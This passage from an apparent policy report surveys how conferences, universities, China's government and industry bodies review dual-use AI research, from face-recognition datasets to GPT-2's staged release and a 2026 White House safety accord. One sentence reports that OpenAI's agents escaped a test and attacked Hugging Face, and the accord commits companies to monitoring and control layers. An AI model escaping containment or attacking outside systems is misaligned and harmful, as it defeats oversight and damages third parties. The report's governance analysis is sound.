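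Licences were not much better at controlling use. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, yet 18 of the 21 repositories with models trained on it offered those models under licences that permitted commercial use. DukeMTMC's licence also excluded commercial purposes, but government use is not commercial, so a security agency could have carried out the surveillance critics feared without breaking the terms.

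The history of Labeled Faces in the Wild also suggests that a single review at publication is too early. Researchers released the dataset in 2007 to test face recognition, which then performed too poorly for most practical uses. Commercial systems produced 3 of the 38 results posted on its website before 2014 and 41 of the 49 posted after 2016. A board that had approved the dataset in 2007 would have needed to reconsider it about ten years later.

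Peng and colleagues recommended that dataset creators keep watching how people use their data, state clearly when and why they withdraw it, and decide on access case by case when the risk is high. Managed access would have restricted the use of DukeMTMC more than the takedown did, because it would have limited the number of copies from the start. It would also have meant more work for the creators, and some of the people consulted for the study said that creating datasets was already undervalued.

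### The rules of the vision conferences

Conferences can discourage the use of withdrawn data by refusing to reward it. CVPR (2021) added advice on withdrawn datasets to its reviewer guidelines that November, more than two years after the takedowns. For its 2025 meeting, CVPR expected authors to have collected and used personal data carefully and in line with its ethics guidelines. Those guidelines descend from a 2021 text by NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. So do the ones used by the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), but the two conferences' rules for 2026 differ in strictness:

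| | CVPR 2026, reviewer guidelines | ECCV 2026, ethics guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of possible harm | Encouraged, and reviewers may not reject a paper solely for leaving it out | Expected when the potential harm is significant |
| Withdrawn datasets | Very close scrutiny, but not in itself a reason for rejection | Authors should not use DukeMTMC-ReID |
| Personal data | Ethics approval, or a clear account of how the authors followed ethical principles | Authors should consider consent, privacy and whether an oversight board approved the work |
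| Serious concerns | Reviewers alert the chairs, who follow up each case | An ethics committee advises the chairs |

CVPR acknowledges in its guidelines that its community has paid less attention to harmful effects than other AI communities. It wants to raise awareness "without introducing a formal policy (yet)". Authors who reuse an existing public dataset do not have to check whether the people in it consented. This is a large gap because Peng and colleagues found that the withdrawn data stayed in circulation through reuse.

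CVPR reviewers may not demand that authors compare their method with others on a withdrawn dataset, though this rule doesn't ban authors from using one. Vision researchers show progress by reporting scores on shared tests, so a paper that avoided DukeMTMC-ReID might otherwise have been rejected for lacking the expected comparison.

ECCV's guidelines are the more specific of the two on surveillance. Their list of possible harms includes analysing bulk surveillance data to predict immigration status or other protected categories, any kind of criminal profiling, and closer monitoring of workers. Papers with significant risks should discuss vulnerable groups, though researchers don't have to consult those groups. The chairs can reject a paper with grave ethical problems but expect to do so only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines don't require them to report how often they do, so outsiders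 cannot tell whether the list has changed what researchers submit.

Any stronger rule would also have to work for thousands of papers at a time. CVPR reviewed 16,092 submissions for its 2026 meeting, 24% more than the year before. If even half involved images of people, a dedicated board would have to review about 8,000 papers for one meeting.

### Consent or application

Moreau and other critics think that review for consent misses the main harm. Even if all 300 students had given valid consent, the classifier would have worked just as well on Uyghurs who had never consented. Consent protects the people in the training data, but most of the harm falls on people the system is later used on. Such a review could also approve a police laboratory with good paperwork while rejecting a harmless study over a missing form.

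Moreau told IPVM that some types of research from China should be blocked. He also told the South China Morning Post that research contributes to dangerous surveillance across the world, and that he concentrates on China because he sees the biggest problems there. Concentrating on China makes sense for a campaigner with limited time, but it would be hard for a board to defend as a rule, because the United States produces more papers linked to surveillance patents than any other country. The board would need to define the kind of research it objects to, wherever the authors work.

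The opposing argument is that identification has many legitimate uses and that reviewers are not qualified to judge governments. *The Use of Closed-Circuit Television and Video in Suicide Prevention* describes software that tracks pedestrians and interprets their behaviour, which might one day help staff reach someone in danger. The same techniques could help the police find a missing child or arrest a protester. If engineers reject papers because they disapprove of the likely customer, their decisions will depend on who sits on the board, and work on border control might be accepted one year and rejected the next.

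This objection is a good reason for boards not to pass general judgment on countries. It is a weaker reason to ignore applications altogether, which was Wiley's position in 2019. A board can use a published standard instead of its members' opinions. ECCV, for example, refers authors to the Toronto Declaration, a statement on equality and discrimination in machine learning. Reviewers can determine whether a system sorts people by ethnicity without agreeing about the Chinese government.

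### Two test cases

A board's decisions will be consistent only if members with different politics tend to answer its questions in the same way. Two questions that seem promising are what the software reports about a person, and whether the research would still make its scientific contribution if the software reported something else.

Ethnicity classification from faces is the easier case because the software reports a protected characteristic that the person may have good reason to hide. ECCV's guidelines use it as an example of an application that authors could replace, and suggest classifying birds instead. Authors lose very little by switching if the method works equally well on birds. If it works only on ethnic groups, as with the facial regions in the 2018 paper, they must show that the benefit outweighs the harm. A vague reference to anthropology would not be enough when police already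 use similar systems against one of the groups.

A journal's refusal to publish one paper would probably have a limited effect. Companies were already offering Uyghur-detecting cameras, so a refusal would not have removed them from use. Its main effect would be to show researchers that such work earns no credit, which could matter over time if other journals did the same.

The board would also need an exception for work that measures bias. To find out whether face recognition fails more often for some groups, researchers need photographs sorted by group. Racial Faces in the Wild is a dataset made for studying racial bias, and researchers have to request it by email. But it contains images from the withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M dataset. A consistent board could approve the purpose of a bias study and still tell its authors to find photographs of people who had agreed to take part.

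General person tracking is much harder to review. Rescuers and secret police both want software that reports where someone is and where they go next. Changing the example in a paper doesn't prevent misuse, because a method tested on footballers will also track protesters. The *Ethics Guidelines* of ICCV, another large vision conference, note that most papers present general methods, while the ethical problems become clear only in a particular application. A board that refused tracking papers would have to refuse the suicide-prevention work too. If it instead judged each paper by its stated purpose, authors would learn to state an acceptable one.

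A board could set conditions consistently. It could require authors to say "people" when they mean people, to show where their footage came from and to avoid withdrawn data. It could also distinguish systems by how long they keep track of someone's identity. Software that detects distress on a station platform needs to follow a person only while they are in view. Re-identification finds the same person again on another camera, perhaps on another day, and is far more useful for building a record of someone's movements. The board could therefore ask for managed access to trained re-identification models without requiring it for ordinary tracking. Boards might differ on which systems need managed access, but authors would know in advance what to expect.

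Conditions on data work best when they are set before anyone starts filming. Peng and colleagues tentatively suggested that conferences let researchers submit proposals for datasets before creating them. Early advice alone would not have been enough for DukeMTMC, because the university's guidelines already called for indoor filming and protected data, and the team inadvertently broke both rules. Someone also needed to check the finished dataset against those rules before its release.

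## What have conference and university review boards achieved?

The two vision conferences adapted their ethics guidelines from those of NeurIPS, which has sent selected papers to ethics reviewers since 2020. These reviewers see the research only after it is finished. Stanford University reviews some AI projects before it funds them. Since December 2023, China's government has required many research organisations to have an ethics committee that approves sensitive projects in advance.

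### From impact statements to a checklist

For its 2020 meeting, NeurIPS required every author to describe how their work might benefit or harm society. Reviewers had to check that the statement was adequate but could not reject a paper for a poor statement alone, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). The call for papers still allowed the conference to refuse a submission on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality.

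*Atomist or Holist?* (2022) lists the usual complaints about such statements: authors had little guidance, did not know what the statements were for, and lost time they could have spent on research. The paper still identifies benefits in them, because researchers can no longer assume that their work will do more good than harm.

In 2021 NeurIPS made the statement optional and introduced a checklist, which authors complete when they submit a paper. A recent version, reproduced in full in *ARA* (Riehl, Marin and colleagues, 2026), has 16 questions, many about whether others could repeat the experiments. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and justify each answer. One question is whether the paper describes "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release of data or models" with a high risk of misuse. In its guidance, NeurIPS suggests usage rules, restricted access or safety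 filters, and asks authors to make their best effort.

An author who has not thought of a misuse can honestly answer that the question does not apply. The checklist also exempts much fundamental research from discussing misuse. For example, someone who improves image generation should mention fake images, but someone who invents a general method for training neural networks need not, even if the method would help others build image generators faster.

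Researchers have studied what authors write more than whether it is true. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* analysed 231 statements from 2021 and described how authors accepted responsibility for preventing harm or assigned it to others. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which a language model checked authors' checklist answers and suggested improvements. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and more than 70% of those who answered a survey found the assistant useful. But the researchers showed that authors could get a better assessment by inventing justifications, so although the assistant can help careful authors, conferences can't use it to verify that a safeguard exists.

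Publishing the answers would let readers compare them with what the authors later release. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, has printed the completed checklist with each accepted paper since the 2025 meeting of EMNLP, one of these conferences. ACL Rolling Review announced the change in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

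NeurIPS added a code of ethics in April 2023. The code rules out research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. It also tells authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure, and says nobody should use surveillance to predict protected characteristics. NeurIPS can refuse to let authors present work that breaks the code, but most provisions ask authors only to consider or communicate a risk.

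### What happened to flagged papers

Ethics review at NeurIPS usually begins when a technical reviewer, or the area chair who oversees the reviewers, flags a paper. Volunteers with relevant expertise then advise the authors and the program committee. Only the committee decides whether to accept the paper. In the table, a dash marks a missing figure.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Received ethics review | Accepted on conditions | Refused on ethical grounds |
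|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | – | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 250 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | – | – | 2 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | – | – | – |

The figures are not fully comparable across years. In 2020, only flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics reviewers, while in 2021 the organisers wanted every flagged paper to get advice. The 2021 figures omit a separate track for datasets, where reviewers flagged ten papers and the organisers rejected one, partly for ethical reasons. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives a total of 500 flagged papers for 2022, but NeurIPS later published the lower, preliminary figure in the table.

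There is little data for the years after 2023. The conference's calls for ethics reviewers in 2024 and 2026 give no counts. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) also gives none, although it reports that main-track submissions had reached 21,575.

From 2020 to 2022, NeurIPS refused seven papers on ethical grounds, or about one in 4,200. Bengio, Raji and colleagues called the reviews "educational, not prohibitive" in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. Three of the seven refusals were closer to delays than to bans. The chairs refused only one main-track paper on ethical grounds in 2021, and did so because its authors could not have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. The two refusals in 2022 had a similar cause, and NeurIPS (2023) noted that it had invited the authors to revise and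 resubmit.

Conditional acceptance may have done more good. In 2020 the conditions included removing problematic datasets and explaining risks more clearly, according to the chairs' account quoted by Computational Complexity (2021). All eight papers that NeurIPS conditionally accepted in 2021 eventually appeared. Authors had a strong reason to comply because meeting the conditions was the last step before publication.

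Reviewers for ACL's 2024 conference flagged 391 papers, but the ethics chairs screened them and found that only 75 needed a full ethics review. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) lists 56 decisions: one paper had no problem, 24 had minor ones, 27 had major ones, and the committee recommended rejecting four. At FAccT (2025), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, reviewers flagged 45 papers, most often because the authors had not mentioned approval from an ethics committee. Reviewers can easily notice a missing approval, but they learn little from it about how others might misuse the research.

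### How reliable are the flags?

In 2021 two separate NeurIPS committees each reviewed the same 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the flags were not purely random, but whether a paper received ethics review still depended heavily on who read it.

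When two ethics reviewers read the same 2021 paper, they disagreed about whether it raised an ethical issue in 26% of cases and agreed that it raised none in about 35%. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked the work. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues found more than 112 flags that came with no explanation. A manual check of 115 papers whose flags named no category found no apparent ethical issue in 103.

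Reviewers also missed papers that they should have flagged. Late in the 2021 process, the organisers searched submissions for withdrawn datasets and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices, and found several. A keyword search is an easy way for a board to check for known kinds of research. It would have caught a paper on the voice system discussed earlier, but would miss a new kind of danger that nobody had listed.

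The flag rate at NeurIPS fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023, and the rate in its datasets track fell much further, from 25% to 11%. The conference welcomed the smaller fall as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That is possible, but reviewers may also have become more selective or less attentive. To distinguish between these explanations, the conference could have ethics specialists check a random sample of unflagged papers.

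Clearer forms have helped a little. In 2023, reviewers in the main track had to name at least one area of concern, and ACL's reviewers must now justify each flag. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* also lists common mistakes and warns that too many flags can delay valuable research.

### Do authors change their research?

The best evidence on this question comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews and the papers it rejects. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched 47,893 ICLR submissions and found 2,498 with ethics flags. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the researchers traced 446 of them to a later public version.

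They compared each pair by hand, looking for changes to the part of the research that had caused concern:

| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly a change in wording | 153 | 34% |
| Change in methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes in the last group included removing identifying information, obtaining consent, testing for safety and restricting access to data. In the rest, authors either ignored the concern or rewrote the discussion around it. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection.

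The 17% is a poor measure of ethics review's success. Some of the concerns were probably mistaken, and authors were right not to act on those. If a third of ICLR's flags were mistaken, roughly as at NeurIPS in 2021, and all 76 changes answered justified concerns, the share would be about a quarter. The study also leaves out papers that ICLR accepted and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. On the other hand, some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. The study also doesn't compare ethics concerns with technical criticism, which authors may ignore just as often after a rejection.

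The researchers invited 25 authors to explain their decisions, but only three agreed. One described peer review as an "editorial process", and another compared it to a coin toss. Three interviews are too few to show what most authors think, but they fit the pattern in the papers.

Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially tell the next conference they submit to about any earlier ethics flag and how they responded. An independent ethics reviewer would reconsider the concern without being bound by the first verdict. This would stop authors from escaping a justified objection by submitting elsewhere. It could also make them answer the same mistaken flag several times, so a conference should let a reviewer close a concern permanently. Checking whether authors had disclosed their flags would be harder at NeurIPS, which publishes rejected papers only if the authors agree.

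They also suggest an ethics review before the full paper, while authors can still change their data and experiments. Some junior researchers wanted something similar from the security conferences. Requiring this early review for every NeurIPS submission would be an enormous task, but it would be more manageable if it covered only projects that collect personal data or test attacks on systems in use.

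### Why ordinary ethics boards miss harms to society

Universities already review some research before it starts. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) protects the people whom researchers study. Federal rules define a human subject as a living person with whom researchers interact or about whom they hold identifiable private information or samples. A team that trains a model on public text may therefore have no human subjects. Even when a study does have them, under the rules the board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among the risks of the research.

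For the voice system, an IRB could ask whether the people who recorded their voices had agreed to it, but it would not ordinarily consider the accountant whom a fraudster later deceives with a copied voice. The restriction is partly sensible because it makes it harder for a local committee to block research whose political consequences its members dislike. But it also leaves the researchers to judge the risk of misuse themselves, unless somebody else reviews it.

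Many researchers seem to have had little help with dual use. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, surveyed people who work on language processing about dual use, which they defined as the malicious reuse of work created for harmless purposes. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support. Although 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, only 46% thought about it often or always, and 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse.

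The survey ran from April to June 2022, before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public, so it does not describe opinion today. Of the 256 people who started it, only 48 finished, nearly all of them in Europe or North America. Even if those 48 had been a random sample, the true share with a positive view could have been anywhere from about 25% to 52%. People who finish a survey on dual use may also care more about the subject than their colleagues do. Most respondents said they had access to an ethics board, which suggests that researchers can have a board without feeling supported on misuse.

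Stanford created its Ethics and Society Review board to cover the harms that IRBs leave out. Researchers who apply for certain university AI grants must include a statement on their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. The funding programme first selects proposals on merit, then sends them to a panel from several disciplines. The panel can question the researchers and ask for changes, and the researchers receive the money only after completing the process.

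In its first year the board handled 41 proposals. *ESR* (2021), a paper by the people who designed and ran the board, reports that the panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups, dual use and unrepresentative data. Among researchers who took part in the study, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects. They also asked for more help thinking through ethical problems.

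The 58% can't be compared directly with ICLR's 17%, because the first figure comes from researchers' opinions and the second from changes in papers. The researchers may also have been reluctant to criticise a process that controlled their funding. Still, as *ESR* argues, early review has the advantage of reaching researchers before they commit to their data, models and evaluation methods. The Stanford team could test the effect of review by publishing each proposal's plan from before and after it, with confidential details removed.

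The board's power comes from the grant, as NIH's power over biologists does, so it does not extend to projects with other funding. Early review can also miss harms. Kaffee and colleagues noted that researchers can often identify possible harms more clearly once they have produced a model or dataset. A project that passed at the proposal stage may need another review before release, especially if it worked better than expected.

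### Review backed by the state

China has a legal basis for review that conferences and universities lack. In 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other government bodies issued the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, which took effect on 1 December. Universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies that work on AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up a review committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. Each committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. It can approve a project, require changes or reject it.

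Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. The official list has seven categories, three of which concern AI:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect human behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise the public or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that carry risks to safety or health.

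The organisation's own committee reviews the project first. A local or sector authority then convenes at least five experts, who normally have 30 days to respond, and the committee must base its decision on their opinion. The government can waive the expert review where another approval system already covers the ethical requirements. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures specifically for AI. They proposed service centres that could review projects for other organisations, which would help small companies without the staff to run a committee.

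Because the rules apply to companies as well as universities, a laboratory can't avoid review by using private money. The second review also means a company's employees don't make the final decision on its most sensitive projects. Both are advantages over conference review, which covers only what authors choose to submit.

Review may not be independent of the government. A rule about systems that can mobilise the public might restrain a manipulative company, but it also suits a state that wants to control political speech. The rules have no separate category for police surveillance. Approval can also come too late, as it did for the Uyghur face study before these rules existed.

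Chinese committees report each year to a government platform, not to the public, so their results are difficult to measure. Without figures on refusals and required changes, outsiders can't tell whether the committees alter more research than NeurIPS does. A government that copies this system should publish those figures and let researchers appeal to someone outside the ministry.

### Expertise and workload

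NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, but their expertise did not match the problems that reviewers flagged. Ninety-two knew about bias and fairness, for which 34 papers were flagged. Only 34 had expertise in privacy and security, for which 51 papers were flagged, and only 13 in legal questions, for which 28 were. Some people were counted in several areas, so the actual shortage was worse. A board for dual-use research would need many more people who understand attacks and criminal misuse.

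Recruitment has improved, with 396 ethics reviewers in 2023, but reviewers still have little time. NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers to review up to five papers each, with a main review period of two weeks that overlapped with another large machine learning conference. In 2021, ethics reviewers often had to read the whole paper to judge whether the authors had dealt with a problem, although the organisers had hoped they could rely on the passages authors pointed to in the checklist.

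Rules can also burden small research groups more than large companies, which have lawyers and ethics staff. In 2022 NeurIPS decided not to require IRB approval from everyone because access to such boards varies greatly between countries. Its code now lets researchers who work directly with participants use an equivalent informal process, such as review by colleagues, if their institution has no formal one. This is fairer to small groups, but colleagues may be too close to the project to object. A shared board paid for by the conferences or funders would give researchers at any institution independent advice without requiring every university to create its own board.

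## What have the Partnership on AI and other industry bodies built?

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. It is a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and charities, and most of its money comes from corporate members and charitable foundations. It can hold meetings, carry out research and publish recommendations, but it can't tell a member what to publish. Its Safety-Critical AI programme began discussing shared publication norms for AI research in 2019, after OpenAI decided that February to withhold the full version of GPT-2.

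### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It produced a coherent nine-paragraph news article from a two-sentence prompt about unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce abuse and spam, so it released the model in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. The sizes are measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

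| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million parameters | Published a paper and code for generating text, but kept back the training code and key parts of the dataset |
| May | 345 million | Offered the two larger versions to partners who were working on countermeasures |
| August | About 770 million | Reported on its first six months of monitoring |
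| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Published its conclusions |

When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but its partners had found reasons for concern. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found its text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. The public therefore already had a model that was nearly as persuasive more than two months before the full release.

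The lack of observed misuse doesn't show that the staged release prevented any. GPT-2 may have been less useful to criminals than OpenAI feared. The monitors may also have overlooked some misuse, since even OpenAI's detector missed about 5% of the full model's text.

Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Crootof thought the decision had started a necessary debate, whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold. Within eight months, several other developers had followed OpenAI's example. The start-up Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot and explained how people could misuse it. Grover's developers decided against releasing a large version of their fake-news model, partly because of OpenAI's argument. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, replicated the full GPT-2 and planned to publish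 it, but changed his mind to support the new norm.

The norm was weak, however. The two master's students who replicated GPT-2 published their version anyway. AI21 Labs justified releasing a 345-million-parameter model on the grounds that models of that size were already public. By that reasoning, each stage of one company's release also allows its competitors to release models of the same size.

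### A simulated review panel

In early March 2019 the Partnership and OpenAI held a dinner for AI researchers to test whether review before publication could work. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how the guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company that had made a breakthrough and could publish a paper, code, training data and a trained model. Different groups considered a system that generated video, one that found software vulnerabilities, and models for conversation and reading comprehension. One of the Partnership's working groups later repeated the exercise.

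The participants doubted that one company could keep a result from the public permanently, because other laboratories were probably making similar progress. They thought it more realistic to ask how long a delay would last and what anyone could do in that time. Several also mentioned that press leaks can push a company into publishing before it is ready. Many would rather have raised the problem at the design stage, when researchers can still change a project or decide against it.

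Twenty researchers then answered a short survey. Some thought openness was still the best norm in almost every case. Others believed review before publication might be useful, and a third group preferred sharing within trusted circles. They agreed that if the field restricted openness at all, the rules should be the same everywhere and not left to each organisation.

Leibowicz and colleagues called the sample unscientific and gave no figures for the three groups. The guests had also chosen to attend a dinner about restricting publication, and one of the hosts had just restricted publication of its own research. The result still matters for the staged proposal because people who disagree about whether to restrict research can apparently agree that uncoordinated restriction is a mistake, much as Stix and Maas hoped the two camps could agree on a practice.

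### Why careful laboratories need each other

The Partnership on AI has described what can go wrong when organisations design their review separately. For example, a company might delay its system to work on safeguards, and a competitor might use the time to launch a similar system without any. A team might withhold its training data for safety reasons, only for a conference to reject the paper because it requires all data to be public. A young researcher might avoid employers with a review process because publishing everything is better for her career.

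Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. A journal could protect a researcher's claim to a discovery by confirming the date it received the paper, or the author could publish a hash of the paper. Researchers could also share a log of accepted but delayed papers with future employers. The journal would need to agree to the delay, so this works only if journals have a common policy.

For other problems that need expert help, the Partnership suggested a pool of security specialists, social scientists, risk analysts and people from affected communities. It would choose members for each case and have them sign non-disclosure agreements, so that companies could ask for advice without informing their competitors. Researchers who followed the advice might receive a certificate. For the voice system, the panel could have included someone from a bank's fraud department. The laboratory might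 not have known how to find such a person without announcing its result.

The same difficulty arises with realistic fake videos, which have no vendor to warn. A researcher could tell people who work on detection, but anyone can claim to be one of them, and whoever checks those claims may be accused of gatekeeping.

### The six recommendations of 2021

The Partnership consulted more widely in May 2020, when it held two public meetings with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, another non-profit. The institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) made six recommendations, including impact statements at every conference and stricter requirements for riskier papers. It also considered the objection that strict rules could create a "black market" for AI research. The full text proposed two measures that would have made later review easier to assess. Before starting a project,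 researchers would publish the results and social effects they expected, and publishers would keep a record of papers they rejected because of risk.

Neither measure was among the six recommendations in the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a white paper published in May 2021. Practice has since moved towards several of them, though unevenly.

| Audience | Recommendation | Adoption |
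|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Report a paper's contribution and purpose, its possible consequences and the computing power used | Partial: NeurIPS asks about much of this in its checklist |
| Researchers | Make discussion of consequences normal | Doubtful: only 46% of those surveyed by Kaffee and colleagues in 2022 often or always thought about dual use |
| Research leaders | Review consequences earlier in a project | Limited: examples include Stanford's grant board and China's ethics committees |
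| Research leaders | Commend researchers who identify harms | Hard to trace, because praise inside a laboratory leaves little public record |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors have considered consequences | Uneven: ECCV expects a discussion of significant harms, while CVPR only encourages one |
| Conferences and journals | Set up a separate review for risky papers | Fairly common at large AI and security conferences |

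The Partnership can't take much credit for this. NeurIPS had ethics reviewers in 2020 and announced its checklist several weeks before the white paper came out. Researchers mostly linked the security conferences' committees to the Linux experiment, and the Chinese government imposed its own rules. The white paper may have helped spread ideas already in use, but it is hard to find a rule that exists because of it.

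In its most useful advice, the Partnership on AI recommended that authors discuss only what their own work adds and cite others for the rest, since everyone who improves face recognition could otherwise write the same paragraph about surveillance. A minor advance might need one sentence, while a breakthrough would need a proper discussion. This would save a lot of time, but a small improvement can also make a harmful technology practical. The white paper leaves such cases to the separate review, which would also consider remedies such as removing details or limiting access to the code.

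The two kinds of review must also stay separate because authors would stop describing risks if reviewers rejected papers for them. Ordinary reviewers should judge only how thoroughly authors have thought about harm, while a separate panel with wider expertise decides whether the harm is too great. The Partnership recognised that authors might still understate their contribution to avoid the work of thinking through harms. Publishing a list of misuses can itself be an information hazard, so reviewers might need to see parts of it that readers do not.

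The white paper also suggested sorting AI research into risk levels, as biologists do with their own research. Research would need closer scrutiny if it let people do something on a vastly larger scale, imitated humans, involved protected characteristics or departed radically from common designs. The voice system would qualify because it imitates humans, and the ethnicity classifier because it involves a protected characteristic. A radically new training method would also qualify, even though the NeurIPS checklist exempts much such work from discussing misuse.

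The Partnership encouraged the AI field to consider an advisory body like the US biosecurity board, and wrote in its white paper that it would be better not to wait for an event comparable to the anthrax attacks.

In October 2023 the Partnership extended its work from research papers to products, publishing draft guidance on the release of foundation models, the large models that other developers adapt for many uses. The change made sense because, as the white paper had noted, AI companies often have no clear line between publishing research and launching a product. The guidance was voluntary, like the earlier recommendations, and its advice depended on how capable a model was and how openly the company planned to release it. For the most capable models, it recommended staged release and restricted access until developers had more confidence in their safeguards, which was close to OpenAI's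 reasoning in 2019.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Four leading AI developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its membership is narrower than the Partnership on AI's, with no universities or civil society groups. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI.

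In theory, such an agreement could solve one of the problems with coordinated disclosure. A researcher at one member company who finds an attack that works on every chatbot would have a confidential way to warn the other members. The agreement would not help an outside researcher who finds such an attack, or a developer that is not a member.

The best-known use of the Forum so far has a strong commercial motive. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in 2026 that the three companies were using it to detect competitors who trained cheaper models on American models' answers. This can be justified on safety grounds, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But US officials have estimated that unauthorised copying costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person familiar with their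 findings.

The report shows that rivals will share sensitive information when they all lose from the same threat. It is much weaker evidence that a company would tell its rivals about a dangerous discovery of its own, since doing so might give them a valuable idea. Outsiders also have little way to judge how well the sharing works. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, but the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment.

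### The White House accord

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, the kind of event that the Partnership had hoped not to wait for. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a one-page accord on the safety of advanced AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, although Microsoft had helped found both the Partnership and the Forum.

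The signatories promised four layers of control:

- **Technical controls:** the company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and stops them from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- **Internal team:** employees check that the controls work and get problems fixed.
- **External auditor:** an independent organisation assesses the controls.
- **Board committee:** independent directors receive reports from the team and the auditor.

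The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so two companies could pass their audits by meeting quite different standards. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which governments could later turn into law.

All six companies agreed to deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. These commitments have deadlines, which the Partnership's recommendations did not, and outsiders can check at least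 some of them, such as whether each company has an auditor in January.

None of the four layers covers the publication of research. The December meeting touched on it, though, because AI companies had recently made discoveries relevant to the security of cryptography. Officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Governments and laboratories can evidently discuss a sensitive result together, but other cryptographers can't test their conclusion without seeing the reasoning behind it.

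### What competition law allows

Companies that coordinate their research decisions may break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The issue became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a waiver so that laboratories could discuss joint limits, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of his plan within hours.

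Nine days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit claiming that the companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The claim may fail, since several executives can support an idea in public without making an agreement, but company lawyers will notice how quickly the lawsuit came.

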